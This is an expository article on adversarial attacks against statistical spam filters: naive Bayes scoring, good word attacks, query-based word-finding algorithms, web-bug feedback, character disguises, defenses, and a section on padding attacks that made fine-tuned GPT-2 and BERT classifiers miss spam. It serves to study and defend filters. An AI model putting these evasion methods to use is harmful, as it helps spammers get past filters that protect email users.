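# Adversarial examples in spam filtering and the robustness research that preceded deep learning

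## How a statistical spam filter scores a message

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model misclassifies it. The term became common after 2013 through research on neural networks, but senders of spam, or unsolicited bulk email, had been making such inputs since about 2003. They learned that small changes to a message's text could get it past a filter that had learned from examples. Researchers soon formalized the problem, with an attacker, a penalty for each change and a classifier to defend. Much of that research concerns a filter that adds up a number for each word in a message and blocks the message if the total is too high. This filter is simple enough that anyone can work out by hand what an attacker should do.

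Early filters used handwritten rules, which work up to a point. In *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that inspired several later filters, Graham (2002) found that blocking every message with the word "click" would stop 79.7% of the spam in one collection, along with 1.2% of the legitimate mail (the email a recipient wants, which some sources call "ham"). After about six months of writing rules, Graham found that rules strict enough to catch the last few percent of spam also blocked more legitimate mail. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998) that such rules also give only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. A statistical filter instead gives a number, which it calculates using training data, a collection of messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail.

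### From text to features

Before the filter can score a message, a program splits the text into words and converts it into a list of features. A feature is one measured property of the message, usually whether a given word occurs in it. If the vocabulary has 500 words, each message becomes a list of 500 ones and zeros that doesn't record word order. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this representation as a "bag of words", though its basic version also records how many times each word occurs.

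Features can include phrases and other properties of a message as well as single words. Sahami and colleagues added about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, such as the hour of arrival and whether the sender's address ended in .edu. They then kept the 500 features that best separated junk from legitimate mail. On 251 test messages, the extra features raised the share of junk caught from 94.3% to 98.3%, and the filter classified no legitimate messages as junk. Later filters used far more features. The filter in *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) distinguished about 187,000 tokens, partly because it treated "free" in a subject line and "free" in the body as different features.

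### Naive Bayes and its log ratios

Write x for the list of features and xᵢ for its i-th entry. The filter needs the odds that a message with features x is spam, and Bayes' theorem splits these odds into two factors:

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) = [P(spam) / P(legit)] × [P(x | spam) / P(x | legit)]

The first factor compares how much spam and how much legitimate mail arrives overall. The second compares how often each class produces exactly this combination of words, and nobody can estimate that directly, since 500 yes-or-no features allow 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations and almost none of them will ever turn up in the training data. Naive Bayes gets around the problem with an assumption that is plainly false: within each class, every word occurs independently of every other. The probability of the combination then becomes a product of probabilities for single words, and those only require counting. Taking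 logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

An example from a December article by Graham (2002) shows the size of the terms. The word "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 legitimate messages, so its frequencies are 0.2 and 0.006. The ratio is about 33, and its natural logarithm is about 3.5. Graham states the same evidence as a probability of 0.971, which is equivalent to odds of 33 to 1.

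Strictly, an absent word is also evidence. "Cash" is missing from 80% of the spams and from 99.4% of the legitimate messages, so its absence counts slightly in a message's favour. One can move the contribution of all the absences into a constant b and correct each word's number accordingly (for "cash" it rises from 3.5 to 3.7). What remains is

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

with one weight wᵢ per feature. A filter of this form is a linear filter: it adds up the weights of the features present and calls the message spam if the sum exceeds a threshold. Words more common in spam have positive weights, words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones, and a word equally common in both has a weight near zero.

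If a word never occurred in the legitimate training mail, its estimated frequency there is zero and its ratio is infinite, so that word alone would determine how every message containing it is classified. The usual fix, which Jurafsky and Martin explain, is to add one to every count. Graham instead kept every word's probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no weight could exceed 4.6 in either direction. Both methods limit how much a spammer can gain from a single word.

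"Naive Bayes" covers a family of filters. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (Metsis et al., 2006) compared five versions, and Graham's filter departs further from the formula than most. Graham's filter assumes equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, counts each occurrence in legitimate mail twice, and uses only the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5. The double counting subtracts about 0.7 from a typical weight. Because a new word can push another out of the fifteen, the filter is linear only for a fixed choice of words.

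The false independence assumption mostly makes the filter overconfident. If "refinance" and "mortgage" nearly always appear together, the second word adds little information, but naive Bayes still gives it full weight. Sahami and colleagues did not believe their filter's probabilities were very accurate, and Graham observed that most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1. The score still tends to rank messages sensibly, which is what a filter needs.

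### Other ways to set the weights

Counting is not the only way to find weights. A maximum entropy filter, which is the same model as logistic regression, has the identical form, and its score is again a log odds. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give the conversion to a probability:

P(spam | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In training, naive Bayes computes each word's weight separately from that word's counts, whereas a maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together until the correct labels of the training messages become as probable as possible. Two words that always occur together then split the weight that either would have received alone. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained both filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, with just under 290,000 features. When both filters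 blocked the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam.

The linear support vector machine also keeps the weighted sum and drops the probabilities altogether. Let y be +1 for a spam message and −1 for a legitimate one, and shift the constant so that the threshold is 0. Training then minimises the total over all messages of the hinge loss,

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

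plus a penalty on large weights. The loss is zero when a message lies on the correct side with at least one unit to spare, and otherwise it grows linearly. A legitimate message that scores −0.5 is on the correct side and still incurs a loss of 0.5, because it sits too close to the boundary. (The distance to the boundary, called the margin, and the penalty, called regularisation, turn out to have a direct link to robustness.) Sahami and colleagues had already recommended support vector machines as a next step, and Drucker, Wu and Vapnik applied them to spam in 1999, in work that Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, cite.

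### The threshold and the price of a mistake

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it delivers. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so whoever sets it has to decide how bad each mistake is.

Nearly everyone who has written about spam filters considers the false positive worse. Deleting a delivered spam takes about a second. A blocked message may be a job offer that the recipient never learns about, and Graham adds an awkward twist: the better a filter gets, the less often people look through what it caught. How much worse is another matter. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, made the choice explicit in 2000. Suppose that a false positive costs λ times as much as a false negative. Blocking a message then has an expected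 cost of λ × P(legit | x), and delivering it an expected cost of P(spam | x). Blocking is cheaper when

P(spam | x) / P(legit | x) > λ

which means that a filter whose score is the log odds should use log λ as its threshold. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its probability of being spam exceeded 99.9%. That corresponds to λ = 999 and a threshold of about 6.9, which Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought reasonable if the system deletes blocked mail unseen. If the system returns a blocked message with a request to send it again to a private address, they suggested λ = 9, a threshold of about 2.2. For a recipient who does not mind the extra work for the sender, λ = 1 will do, and the threshold is 0. Graham's cutoff of 0.9 also implies λ = 9, which fits the essay's remark that losing legitimate mail is an order of magnitude worse than receiving spam.

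It is very hard for a filter to be useful at the high ratio, λ = 999, which counts one blocked legitimate message as heavily as 999 missed spams. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested naive Bayes on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. Having no filter would let through only those 481 spams, so a single false positive made the filter worse than having none. The filter avoided false positives only when it used 300 features, and it then missed more than a third of the spam. They concluded that the filter was not viable where blocked mail is deleted, though it was clearly worth having at the two lower ratios.

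Sahami and colleagues were more positive about their own trial, which covered one user's mail for one week. Their filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. By their own ratio, those three mistakes counted as much as 2,997 delivered spams. But they found that the user would hardly have missed the three messages. Two were news stories about the search engine industry, and the third was a junk message that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". That is a fair defence of the filter, but it also suggests that a single λ for all legitimate mail is a crude measure of what people care about.

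*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) defines the gap as the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold. The filter blocks any message with a positive gap, so a spammer has to bring the gap down to zero or below.

### A toy filter

A filter with seven words illustrates the arithmetic. Its constant and threshold are both 0, and every word outside the list has weight 0. The last column shows what each weight means as a naive Bayes log ratio, ignoring the small correction for absent words.

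| Word | Weight | Frequency in spam compared with legitimate mail |
|---|---|---|
| refinance | +2.8 | 16 times as high |
| cheap | +1.5 | 4.5 times as high |
| click | +1.1 | 3 times as high |
| Monday | −0.5 | about three fifths |
| attached | −1.0 | about a third |
| thesis | −2.0 | about a seventh |
| seminar | −2.5 | about a twelfth |

The message "Refinance cheap click" scores 2.8 + 1.5 + 1.1 = 5.4. This score is a log odds, equal to about 220 to 1 in favour of spam, so the filter blocks the message. If the spammer adds the words "seminar", "thesis" and "attached" at the bottom, they contribute −5.5 and the score falls to −0.1. The filter then delivers the message with its sales pitch intact.

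Adding two words is not enough to get the message past the filter. The two words with the most negative weights, "seminar" and "thesis", together lower the score by only 4.5, to 0.9. Repeating a word does not help, because the feature records only whether the word occurs. The only three words that work are "seminar", "thesis" and "attached". The next-best set replaces "attached" with "Monday" and lowers the score by 5.0, which leaves the message 0.4 above the threshold. If each added word counts as one unit of effort, evading the filter by adding words takes at least three units.

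The number of words a spammer must add depends on the threshold. At λ = 9 the threshold is 2.2, the gap shrinks to 3.2, and adding "seminar" and "attached" is enough to get the message through. At λ = 999 the filter delivers the original message unchanged. A filter that is more cautious about blocking legitimate mail is therefore easier to evade. Lowd and Meek saw this on real mail, where their filters became more vulnerable when they allowed fewer false positives.

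### When the sender reacts

All these training methods assume that training mail and future mail come from the same source. In statistical terms, this means each message is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. If that holds, word frequencies in last month's mail are good estimates of next month's, and the error rate on test messages is a good estimate of the error rate in use.

A spammer who has worked out the toy filter's weights breaks the assumption. "Seminar" has a weight of −2.5 because it was twelve times rarer in spam than in legitimate mail, but it stops being rare in spam once spammers add it. Dalvi and colleagues distinguished this from ordinary drift, such as spammers starting to advertise a new product. Methods for drifting data allow the source to change over time, but they do not allow the change to depend on the classifier. Here it does, because spammers would have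 added different words if the weights had been different.

Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem. Sahami and colleagues tested their filter on mail that arrived after the training mail, which is good practice and would expose some drift, but the senders of that mail had not adapted to the new filter. Graham anticipated the problem, writing in 2003 that errors in spam filtering also come from "a live human spammer working actively to defeat your filter". In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) still started from the point that traditional classifiers assume similar training and test data, and that attackers violate this assumption.

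An attacker can interfere with a filter at two stages. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion" for attacks on a model already in use, in which the attacker alters the inputs, and "poisoning" for attacks during training, in which the attacker may insert or modify training examples. Adding "seminar", "thesis" and "attached" to a message is evasion, because it moves the message across the threshold without changing the filter's weights. To poison the filter, an attacker might send out large amounts of junk full of the word "seminar", wait for recipients to report it as spam, and let the next round of training raise the word's weight until the filter starts to block real invitations. If a filter retrains on its users' reports, the same message can be part of both attacks, because an evasive message that a recipient reports becomes training data.

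## Adding innocent words to spam

The spammer who padded "Refinance cheap click" with three extra words knew the toy filter's weights. Real spammers don't, and in 2002 it was reasonable to hope that this would protect the filter. Graham (2002) argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that spammers could get past a statistical filter only by using fewer incriminating words or more innocent ones. Graham thought spammers could not use the second method because the most innocent words in anyone's mail are the names of friends and family and the terms that person uses at work. These words differ for every recipient, and spammers "have no way of figuring out what they are".

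Adding neutral words in bulk would not help spam get past Graham's filter. The filter scores an email using only the fifteen words whose spam probabilities are furthest from neutral, so a word like "onion" would not displace one like "viagra".

In what Lowd and Meek call a good word attack, the spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Graham's case against it assumes that every recipient has a personal filter. Yet in the same article he urged AOL and Microsoft to start their customers off with a filter trained on everybody's mail, because the people most likely to answer spam would never bother to train their own. A shared filter has the same weights for everyone, so a spammer who finds its innocent words can use them on every customer.

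### Finding one person's innocent words

Personal filters were hard but not impossible to beat. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he had presented at a conference at MIT in 2004, both on POPFile, a naive Bayes filter. The first added random words to a short spam. POPFile delivered 0.04% of the resulting messages.

The second attack used feedback. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's email program fetches when it displays the message. The sender can tell from the request for the image that the message got through. Graham-Cumming trained a second naive Bayes filter on these reports to learn which added words were associated with delivery. After 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past POPFile.

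Some of the words, such as "Berkshire" and "Marriott", looked bizarre, and a reader of a Python mailing list wondered why a filter would let them through. Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. If so, the best words are personal, as Graham said, but he was wrong that nobody else can find them.

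Still, sending 10,000 messages is a lot of work for one inbox, and the attack fails if the email program doesn't load remote images. An easier method is to search online for words that appear near the victim's email address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in the same discussion, reported trying this on himself and finding that around 40% of the uncommon words were "pure ham". The method was less effective than the web bugs, but it required no test messages.

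Peters had occasionally seen an even simpler method, in which the spammer replied to the victim's own post on a public mailing list and quoted it in full. Such a message is almost certain to contain words that count as innocent in the victim's filter. Getting past the filter doesn't guarantee a sale, though, because someone who opens an apparent reply and finds an advertisement is more likely to be angry than to buy anything.

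### One short spam, padded many times

Wittel and Wu tested how well a spammer could evade a filter without any feedback. They started with one spam email advertising a spyware remover, which consisted of only a sender, a subject line, one sentence and a link. They added 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300 or 400 random words to it, making 1,000 variants for each number. They did this once with words from a dictionary and once with words from a list of common English words, from which they had removed those that looked typical of spam.

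They tested two filters with training mail drawn from public collections of 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages. CRM114 caught every variant. Adding common words even moved its scores further towards spam, possibly because the random text contained sequences that it had learned to associate with spam. SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure", classified 943 of the 1,000 variants as legitimate when 100 common words were added. After training on the original spam, it still classified 735 as legitimate.

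The developers of SpamBayes had doubts about the test. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on their mailing list, Pitt (2004) objected that the test spam had almost no headers, the technical lines that record a message's sender and route. Real mail always has headers, and they give a filter a good deal of evidence. Pitt also suspected that 3,000 legitimate messages from a public collection would contain far more common words than one person's mail. In the same thread, Epler (2004) looked up the 100 most common English words in a personal SpamBayes database and found that few were more than slight evidence that a message was legitimate.

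Meyer (2004), also in that thread, added that the experiment mixed mail from different sources and that the effect of editing the word list was hard to judge. Meyer then reran the experiment, first on public mail and then on personal mail. The attack succeeded again on public mail, where SpamBayes classified 781 of 1,000 variants with 100 common words as legitimate, but it never succeeded on personal mail. The table shows how many variants SpamBayes classified as spam / unsure / legitimate, with the original results in the two middle columns and the results for Meyer's personal mail on the right.

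| Words added | Public mail, dictionary words | Public mail, common words | One user's own mail, common words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 941 / 59 / 0 |
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 | 792 / 208 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 | 657 / 343 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 | 505 / 495 / 0 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 387 / 613 / 0 |
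| 300 | 0 / 171 / 829 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 97 / 903 / 0 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 173 / 827 / 0 |

Meyer used the same nearly headerless spam in both runs and changed only the mail on which the filter had trained, so the missing headers can't explain why the results differ. The comparison directly tests Graham's argument and supports it well. Common English words are innocent in a public collection, but much less so in one person's inbox. With two other ways of choosing the training messages, SpamBayes caught more than 900 of the 1,000 longest variants outright.

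The defence still isn't perfect, because the filter marked many variants as "unsure" and somebody has to look through those. Meyer's test also used one person's mail and one spam, which is a small basis for conclusions about spam in general.

### Guessing the words of a shared filter

Lowd and Meek studied the case that Graham's argument doesn't cover, a single filter for the customers of a large email service. They tested their two Hotmail filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 10,000 later messages received by other users. They set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of the legitimate mail, far more than any real service would accept, though users had mislabelled some of those messages. A filter that blocks less legitimate mail is easier to evade, so their results, if anything, overstate how hard it is to evade a realistic filter.

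The two filters produce scores on different scales, so Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights to make the median gap among the spams it blocked equal to 1. A word with a rescaled weight of −0.01 then closes 1% of the median gap, and adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. If "Refinance cheap click", with its gap of 5.4, were the median spam for the toy filter, "seminar" would have a rescaled weight of −2.5 / 5.4, or about −0.46.

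Lowd and Meek first tried three kinds of word list that a spammer could compile without sending a single test message.

The simplest is a random selection from a dictionary, and it backfires. The average dictionary word had a positive weight in both filters. Adding 132 of them would double the median spam's gap in the naive Bayes filter. Spam made up most of all email by then, and many spams already contained random words, so an arbitrary word was more likely to come from spam than from legitimate mail. In effect, earlier spammers had used the dictionary up. (Dictionary words did work on SpamBayes in Wittel and Wu's test, which surprised them too. They suggested that differences in the training mail might be the reason.)

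The second list contains frequent words. Spammers have little access to other people's legitimate mail, so Lowd and Meek used four substitutes: Reuters news articles, written English, spoken English, and messages from the discussion network Usenet. The most frequent words in these collections are only weakly innocent on average. Even with the best collection, Usenet, spammers needed 898 words against naive Bayes and 845 against maximum entropy.

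Common words are common in spam too, so the frequency-ratio list ranks each word by its frequency in one of the four collections divided by its frequency in a public archive of spam. This is nearly the calculation that produces a naive Bayes weight, and a spammer with the filter's own training mail could recover the weights exactly. With Reuters articles standing in for legitimate mail, adding 112 words was enough to get the median spam past the naive Bayes filter. With Usenet messages, 149 words were enough to get it past the maximum entropy filter.

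But a spammer can't count on those two figures, because the best collection for one filter was the worst for the other. Getting past the maximum entropy filter took 735 words with the Reuters list. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would have done best with spoken English, which took 159 words against one and 256 against the other. That many words would make a short advertisement much longer, but the extra text costs almost nothing to send.

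### Asking the filter

A spammer who can open an account with the email service can do better by sending test messages to it and seeing which ones arrive. Each test is a membership query, meaning that the spammer learns only whether the filter blocks the message, not its score. Blocking remote images does not prevent this, because the spammer owns the inbox.

The obvious experiment is to add one word to a spam and see whether it gets through. This usually reveals nothing, because the gap is too large for any single word to close. Lowd and Meek therefore begin by looking for a message that the filter only just blocks. Their procedure, FindWitness, needs one spam that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it delivers:

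1. Take the legitimate message and remove a word that does not occur in the spam. If no such word remains, add a word from the spam instead.
2. Send the result to the filter.
3. Repeat until the filter blocks it, and keep the last two versions.

In the toy filter, suppose the spam is "Refinance cheap click" and the legitimate message contains "click", "attached" and "Monday", for a score of −0.4. Removing "Monday" raises the score to 0.1, and the filter blocks the message. The spammer now has two messages that differ by one word and lie just either side of the threshold. The filter blocks "click attached" and delivers "click attached Monday".

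The First-N algorithm adds each dictionary word in turn to the barely blocked message. If the filter delivers the result, the word is good, but the test doesn't measure how good. The algorithm stops when it has found as many good words as the spammer wants. If the spammer wants two and tests the toy vocabulary alphabetically, it returns "Monday" and "seminar", whose weights sum to −3.0. It stops before testing "thesis", which is much better than "Monday".

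Best-N ranks good words by testing them alongside bad ones. It first tries every word in the dictionary on both messages. A word is good if it gets the barely blocked message delivered, and bad if it gets the barely delivered message blocked. Best-N then adds one bad word to the barely blocked message and checks which good words can still get it delivered. In the toy filter, adding "cheap" raises the score from 0.1 to 1.6. "Thesis" and "seminar" can each bring it back down to the threshold but "Monday" can't, so they must have larger weights than "Monday" and are the best two words for a spammer who wanted two.

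On a real vocabulary, each bad word divides the good words into a stronger and a weaker group. If the stronger group has at least as many words as the spammer still needs, the algorithm discards the weaker group. If it has fewer, the algorithm adds them all to the final list and continues searching among the rest. If it makes no progress with ten bad words in a row, it fills the remaining places at random from the words still under consideration.

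Both algorithms can fail. FindWitness may end on a word with a very large weight, which leaves a gap that few other words can close. The bad words may also all outweigh the good ones, so no ranking is possible. Lowd and Meek found the first problem rare in practice, and a spammer who runs into it can start again with another pair of messages.

They ran each algorithm 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table compares the results with the best lists that required no queries.

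| Method | Naive Bayes: words added (queries) | Maximum entropy: words added (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best frequency-ratio list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Most of the cost of Best-N comes from its first step, since testing 23,000 words on two messages takes 46,000 queries. Whether that is expensive depends on the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The spammer pays for the list once and can add it to any number of different advertisements. (Lowd and Meek treated the cheapest way to disguise one particular message as a separate problem.)

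The maximum entropy filter is more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, but nine added words are enough to get spam past it. The average negative weight is almost the same in both filters, at −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy, but the extremes are very different. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter is −0.13, so getting the median spam through takes at least eight words. In the maximum entropy filter it is −0.63, so a single word can lower the score by almost two thirds of the amount needed. Best-N finds such words, but a guess based on old news articles will mostly miss them, which is why maximum entropy held up slightly better against the best lists compiled without queries.

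Part of the reason is probably how the two filters handle words that occur together. Naive Bayes gives each of them full weight, so a typical spam accumulates a very large gap, and any single innocent word closes little of it. With maximum entropy, the gap reflects the evidence more accurately, but one strongly innocent word can close much more of it. A heavier penalty on large weights made the attack harder but did not remove the difference between the filters.

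Lowd and Meek doubted most of the defences they considered, and only frequent retraining seemed to help. If a filter looked for lists of unrelated words, the spammer could search the web for ordinary paragraphs containing many of the words that make a message look legitimate. If the filter gave random wrong answers to mislead a spammer testing it, the spammer could repeat each query and take the majority answer, while real users would have to live with the errors.

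### Judging the parts of a message separately

A good word attack works because a linear filter adds everything up, and "seminar" at the bottom of a message cancels "refinance" at the top. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, proposed to stop the cancelling. Their filter splits a message into parts, scores each part, and treats the message as spam if any part is spam:

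P(legit | message) = P(legit | part 1) × P(legit | part 2) × …

The padded toy message scores −0.1 as a whole, which gives it a 47.5% probability of being spam. If the sales pitch is in one part and the innocent words are in another, the pitch alone scores 5.4, a spam probability of 99.5%. The product then can't exceed the remaining 0.5%, however innocent the other part is. The filter has to learn new weights for this. With the old ones, it would block a real seminar invitation that contained the word "click", because "click" would be in a part of its own with a score of 1.1.

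The difficulty is separating the sales pitch from the added innocent words without knowing which is which. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four methods. Split-half cuts the message in the middle, on the assumption that spammers add innocent words at the beginning or the end. Split-term ignores position and sorts the words into three groups, according to whether they are typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail, or neutral in the training mail. The other two methods compare the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one.

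They sorted 36,674 messages from a public collection by date into eleven sets, and trained the filters on each set before testing them on the next. They added up to 500 innocent words to half of the spam and set each filter so that 90% of what it blocked was spam. They then measured recall, the share of all spam that a filter catches. A filter that caught all of the unaltered spam and none of the altered spam would have a recall of 0.5.

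Naive Bayes's recall fell from 0.984 to exactly that figure. An ordinary maximum entropy filter fell from 0.986 to 0.567, and a support vector machine from 0.984 to 0.531. Split-half did a little better, falling from 0.972 to 0.673, while split-term fell only from 0.963 to 0.927. These drops occurred even though only about 10% of the added words were among the 500 features that the filters used.

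Without any attack, however, split-term missed 3.7% of the spam, while the ordinary maximum entropy filter missed 1.4%, so a user whose spam contained no padding would see more than twice as much of it with split-term.

A better-informed attacker can do much more damage. Jorgensen and colleagues simulated a spammer who knew the training mail and the features, and who added every useful innocent word to every spam. Split-term's recall dropped to 0.743, and almost a quarter of the messages it blocked were now legitimate. The maximum entropy filter's recall was 0.057. Split-term was clearly the best of the filters, but Jorgensen and colleagues considered all of them defeated for practical purposes.

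Split-half has its own weakness because the spammer decides where the innocent words go. When Jorgensen and colleagues put three innocent words before and after every six words of the pitch, recall fell from 0.673 to 0.506. A very large block of innocent words has a similar effect because it spills into the half with the pitch. In a later chapter on the same defence, *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters with Instance Differentiation*, Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge therefore require that the splitting method itself not give attackers a loophole. Split-term meets this requirement for word position, but it depends on recognising the words of the pitch, and Jorgensen and colleagues took no measures against spammers who disguise them.

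### Added text against language models

A neural language model processes words in context rather than simply adding them up, so it could in principle learn that a paragraph about a seminar doesn't make an offer to refinance a mortgage any less likely to be spam. But training doesn't necessarily teach it this. If a name occurs only in legitimate mail, treating that name as a sign of legitimate mail improves the model's accuracy on the training data, just as it does for a linear filter.

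In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tested GPT-2 and BERT after training them further to recognise spam. They used two collections of mail, one from the energy company Enron and one from a linguistics mailing list. Without an attack, the filters missed between 1% and 3% of the spam.

Tang and Li found innocent words without querying these filters. They trained a separate support vector machine and altered the word measurements of some spams in small steps until it classified them as legitimate. From the words whose measurements had changed most, they kept those that occurred only in legitimate mail. This gave 11 words for Enron, including "kaminski" and "enrononline", and 23 for the mailing list, including "phonetic" and "workshop". They inserted the words either as a bare list or in made-up sentences, reasoning that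 sentences might work better against a language model.

The results depended heavily on where the text was added. When it was at the beginning, both filters missed all the spam in both collections. They missed 33% to 52% when it came after the first sentence, and 5% to 21% when it came after the third. Adding the text at the end, where spammers traditionally put padding, raised the share of missed spam to only 2% to 10%. Sentences worked slightly better than lists overall.

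Words chosen to fool a linear filter can also fool a language model, but the sizes of these effects are hard to trust. The filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a message. Rare names like "enrononline" break into several tokens each, so padding at the beginning probably left little or no room for the spam, and a filter given only innocent text would be likely to deliver the message. Padding at the end of a message longer than 32 tokens would have had no effect, because the filter would never have read it.

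Tang and Li instead attribute the pattern to the influence that the beginning of a text has on how a model processes the rest. That might be true of GPT-2, which reads from left to right, but BERT showed the same pattern even though it takes in the words on both sides at once. Jorgensen and colleagues had run into a similar problem in 2008 with a filter based on data compression. It seemed fairly resistant to padding until they noticed that it discarded everything after the first 2,500 bytes, perhaps including the padding. When they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, its recall under attack fell to 0.627. A fairer test of the language models would let them read whole messages and compare the innocent words with the same amount of neutral text.

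Tang and Li also had an advantage that Graham thought spammers would never have, because they found their words in the same collections from which the filters had learned. An outsider would have to discover private vocabulary like "kaminski" somehow. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how a filter built on a current model would respond.

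Even if the 100% figure is correct, the attack is less useful to a spammer than it looks. The padding has to come at the start of the email to work that well, so the recipient reads it first. Someone who opens an email that begins with a sentence about Kaminski, ListBot and EnronOnline will probably delete it before reaching the offer.

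## Disguising and rewriting the words of a spam message

Padding a message leaves its incriminating words in place. Spammers can instead disguise those words or rewrite the message without them. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) considered disguising words a complete failure so far, and rewriting too much work for most spammers.

The toy filter shows why a spammer would disguise words. If the sender of "Refinance cheap click" writes "Ref1nance che4p cl1ck" instead, the filter has no weight for any of these strings. The score falls from 5.4 to 0, and the filter delivers the message. The sender has to disguise all three words, because even "click" alone would add 1.1 to the score.

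Disguising words can lower a message's score no further than b, the filter's constant, which is the score of a message with no known words. In the toy filter, b equals the threshold, which is just low enough to get through. If b is above the threshold, as it can be when most incoming mail is spam, the spammer also has to add innocent words.

### Reading, splitting and scoring

A disguise can interfere with any of three steps: extracting the text from the message, splitting it into words, or scoring them.

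A misspelling such as "V1agra" interferes only with scoring, because the filter has no entry for it. Graham's filter gave unseen words a spam probability of 0.4, which counted slightly toward classifying a message as legitimate.

Spammers can disguise a word by putting spaces between its letters, as in "S E X", or by inserting tags from HTML, the markup language that controls a message's layout. A filter that splits the message into words then treats the letters as separate words, while the recipient still sees one. A better splitter can rejoin the letters or ignore the tags.

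More elaborate HTML tricks interfere with extraction because a message's source code can differ greatly from what appears on the screen. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a news report on a talk by Graham-Cumming at MIT, describes a spam message whose source contained words written one letter per line, with a table that put the letters back in order on the recipient's screen. Other spammers sent a harmless plain-text version alongside an HTML version with the sales pitch, or used a script that inserted the pitch after the message had loaded. Graham-Cumming advised making filters work on what the recipient sees, for example by comparing the two versions of a message and either decoding scripts or blocking them.

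If a spammer sends the pitch as an image, the recipient can still read it, but a filter that only processes text finds no words in the message. The filter would have to recognise the letters in the image before it could score the pitch.

### How a disguise becomes evidence

Graham found that all these tricks made spam easier to catch. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of .9848 and "V1agra" one of .9998. As log odds these are about 4.2 and 8.5, so the disguised word counted about twice as much as the plain one. People sometimes have a legitimate reason to write "Viagra" but almost never to write "V1agra". Graham admitted that the difference would be smaller for most people, because much of his own mail was about spam and often mentioned Viagra.

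The toy filter would learn in the same way. Suppose "ref1nance" appears in 50 of 1,000 reported spams and in none of 500 legitimate messages. Adding one to each count gives a ratio of about 25 and a weight of 3.2, compared with 2.8 for "refinance".

Graham made the same argument about the other disguises. A lone "S" in the subject line had a spam probability of .9427, since legitimate mail rarely contains fragments of words. The HTML tags that display an image also had very high spam probabilities, as did links to sites that earlier spams had advertised. Many spams had shrunk to a single linked image, and the HTML for that was still enough to catch them. Wittel and Wu agreed that most of what evasion methods produce is unique to spam, and thought this was why the simpler attacks failed.

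The argument works only for disguises that the filter has already seen. Graham thought this was enough, because to evade the filter, a spammer would have to be the first to use nearly every misspelling. That was plausible when people invented misspellings by hand. But modern character sets include letters from other scripts that look like Latin letters. If each of the six letters in "Viagra" had five look-alikes, there would be 46,655 disguised spellings, and a filter that looks up whole words would have to learn each one separately. A program could put a different spelling in every message.

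### Look-alike characters

One remedy is to represent words so that similar spellings get similar representations. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoding that has no vocabulary. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each character's code number as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then turns these 384 digits into 256 numbers, which a classifier can use in place of the word.

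The network learned from words in more than 157 languages, most of them altered by random insertions, deletions, substitutions or swapped letters. It was trained to give two variants of the same word similar lists, so "V1agra" should end up close to "Viagra" even if no spammer has used that spelling before. In tests on ordinary text classification, models with this encoding were about 1% more accurate than models with other encodings, and up to 15% more resilient when a fifth of the words contained typos.

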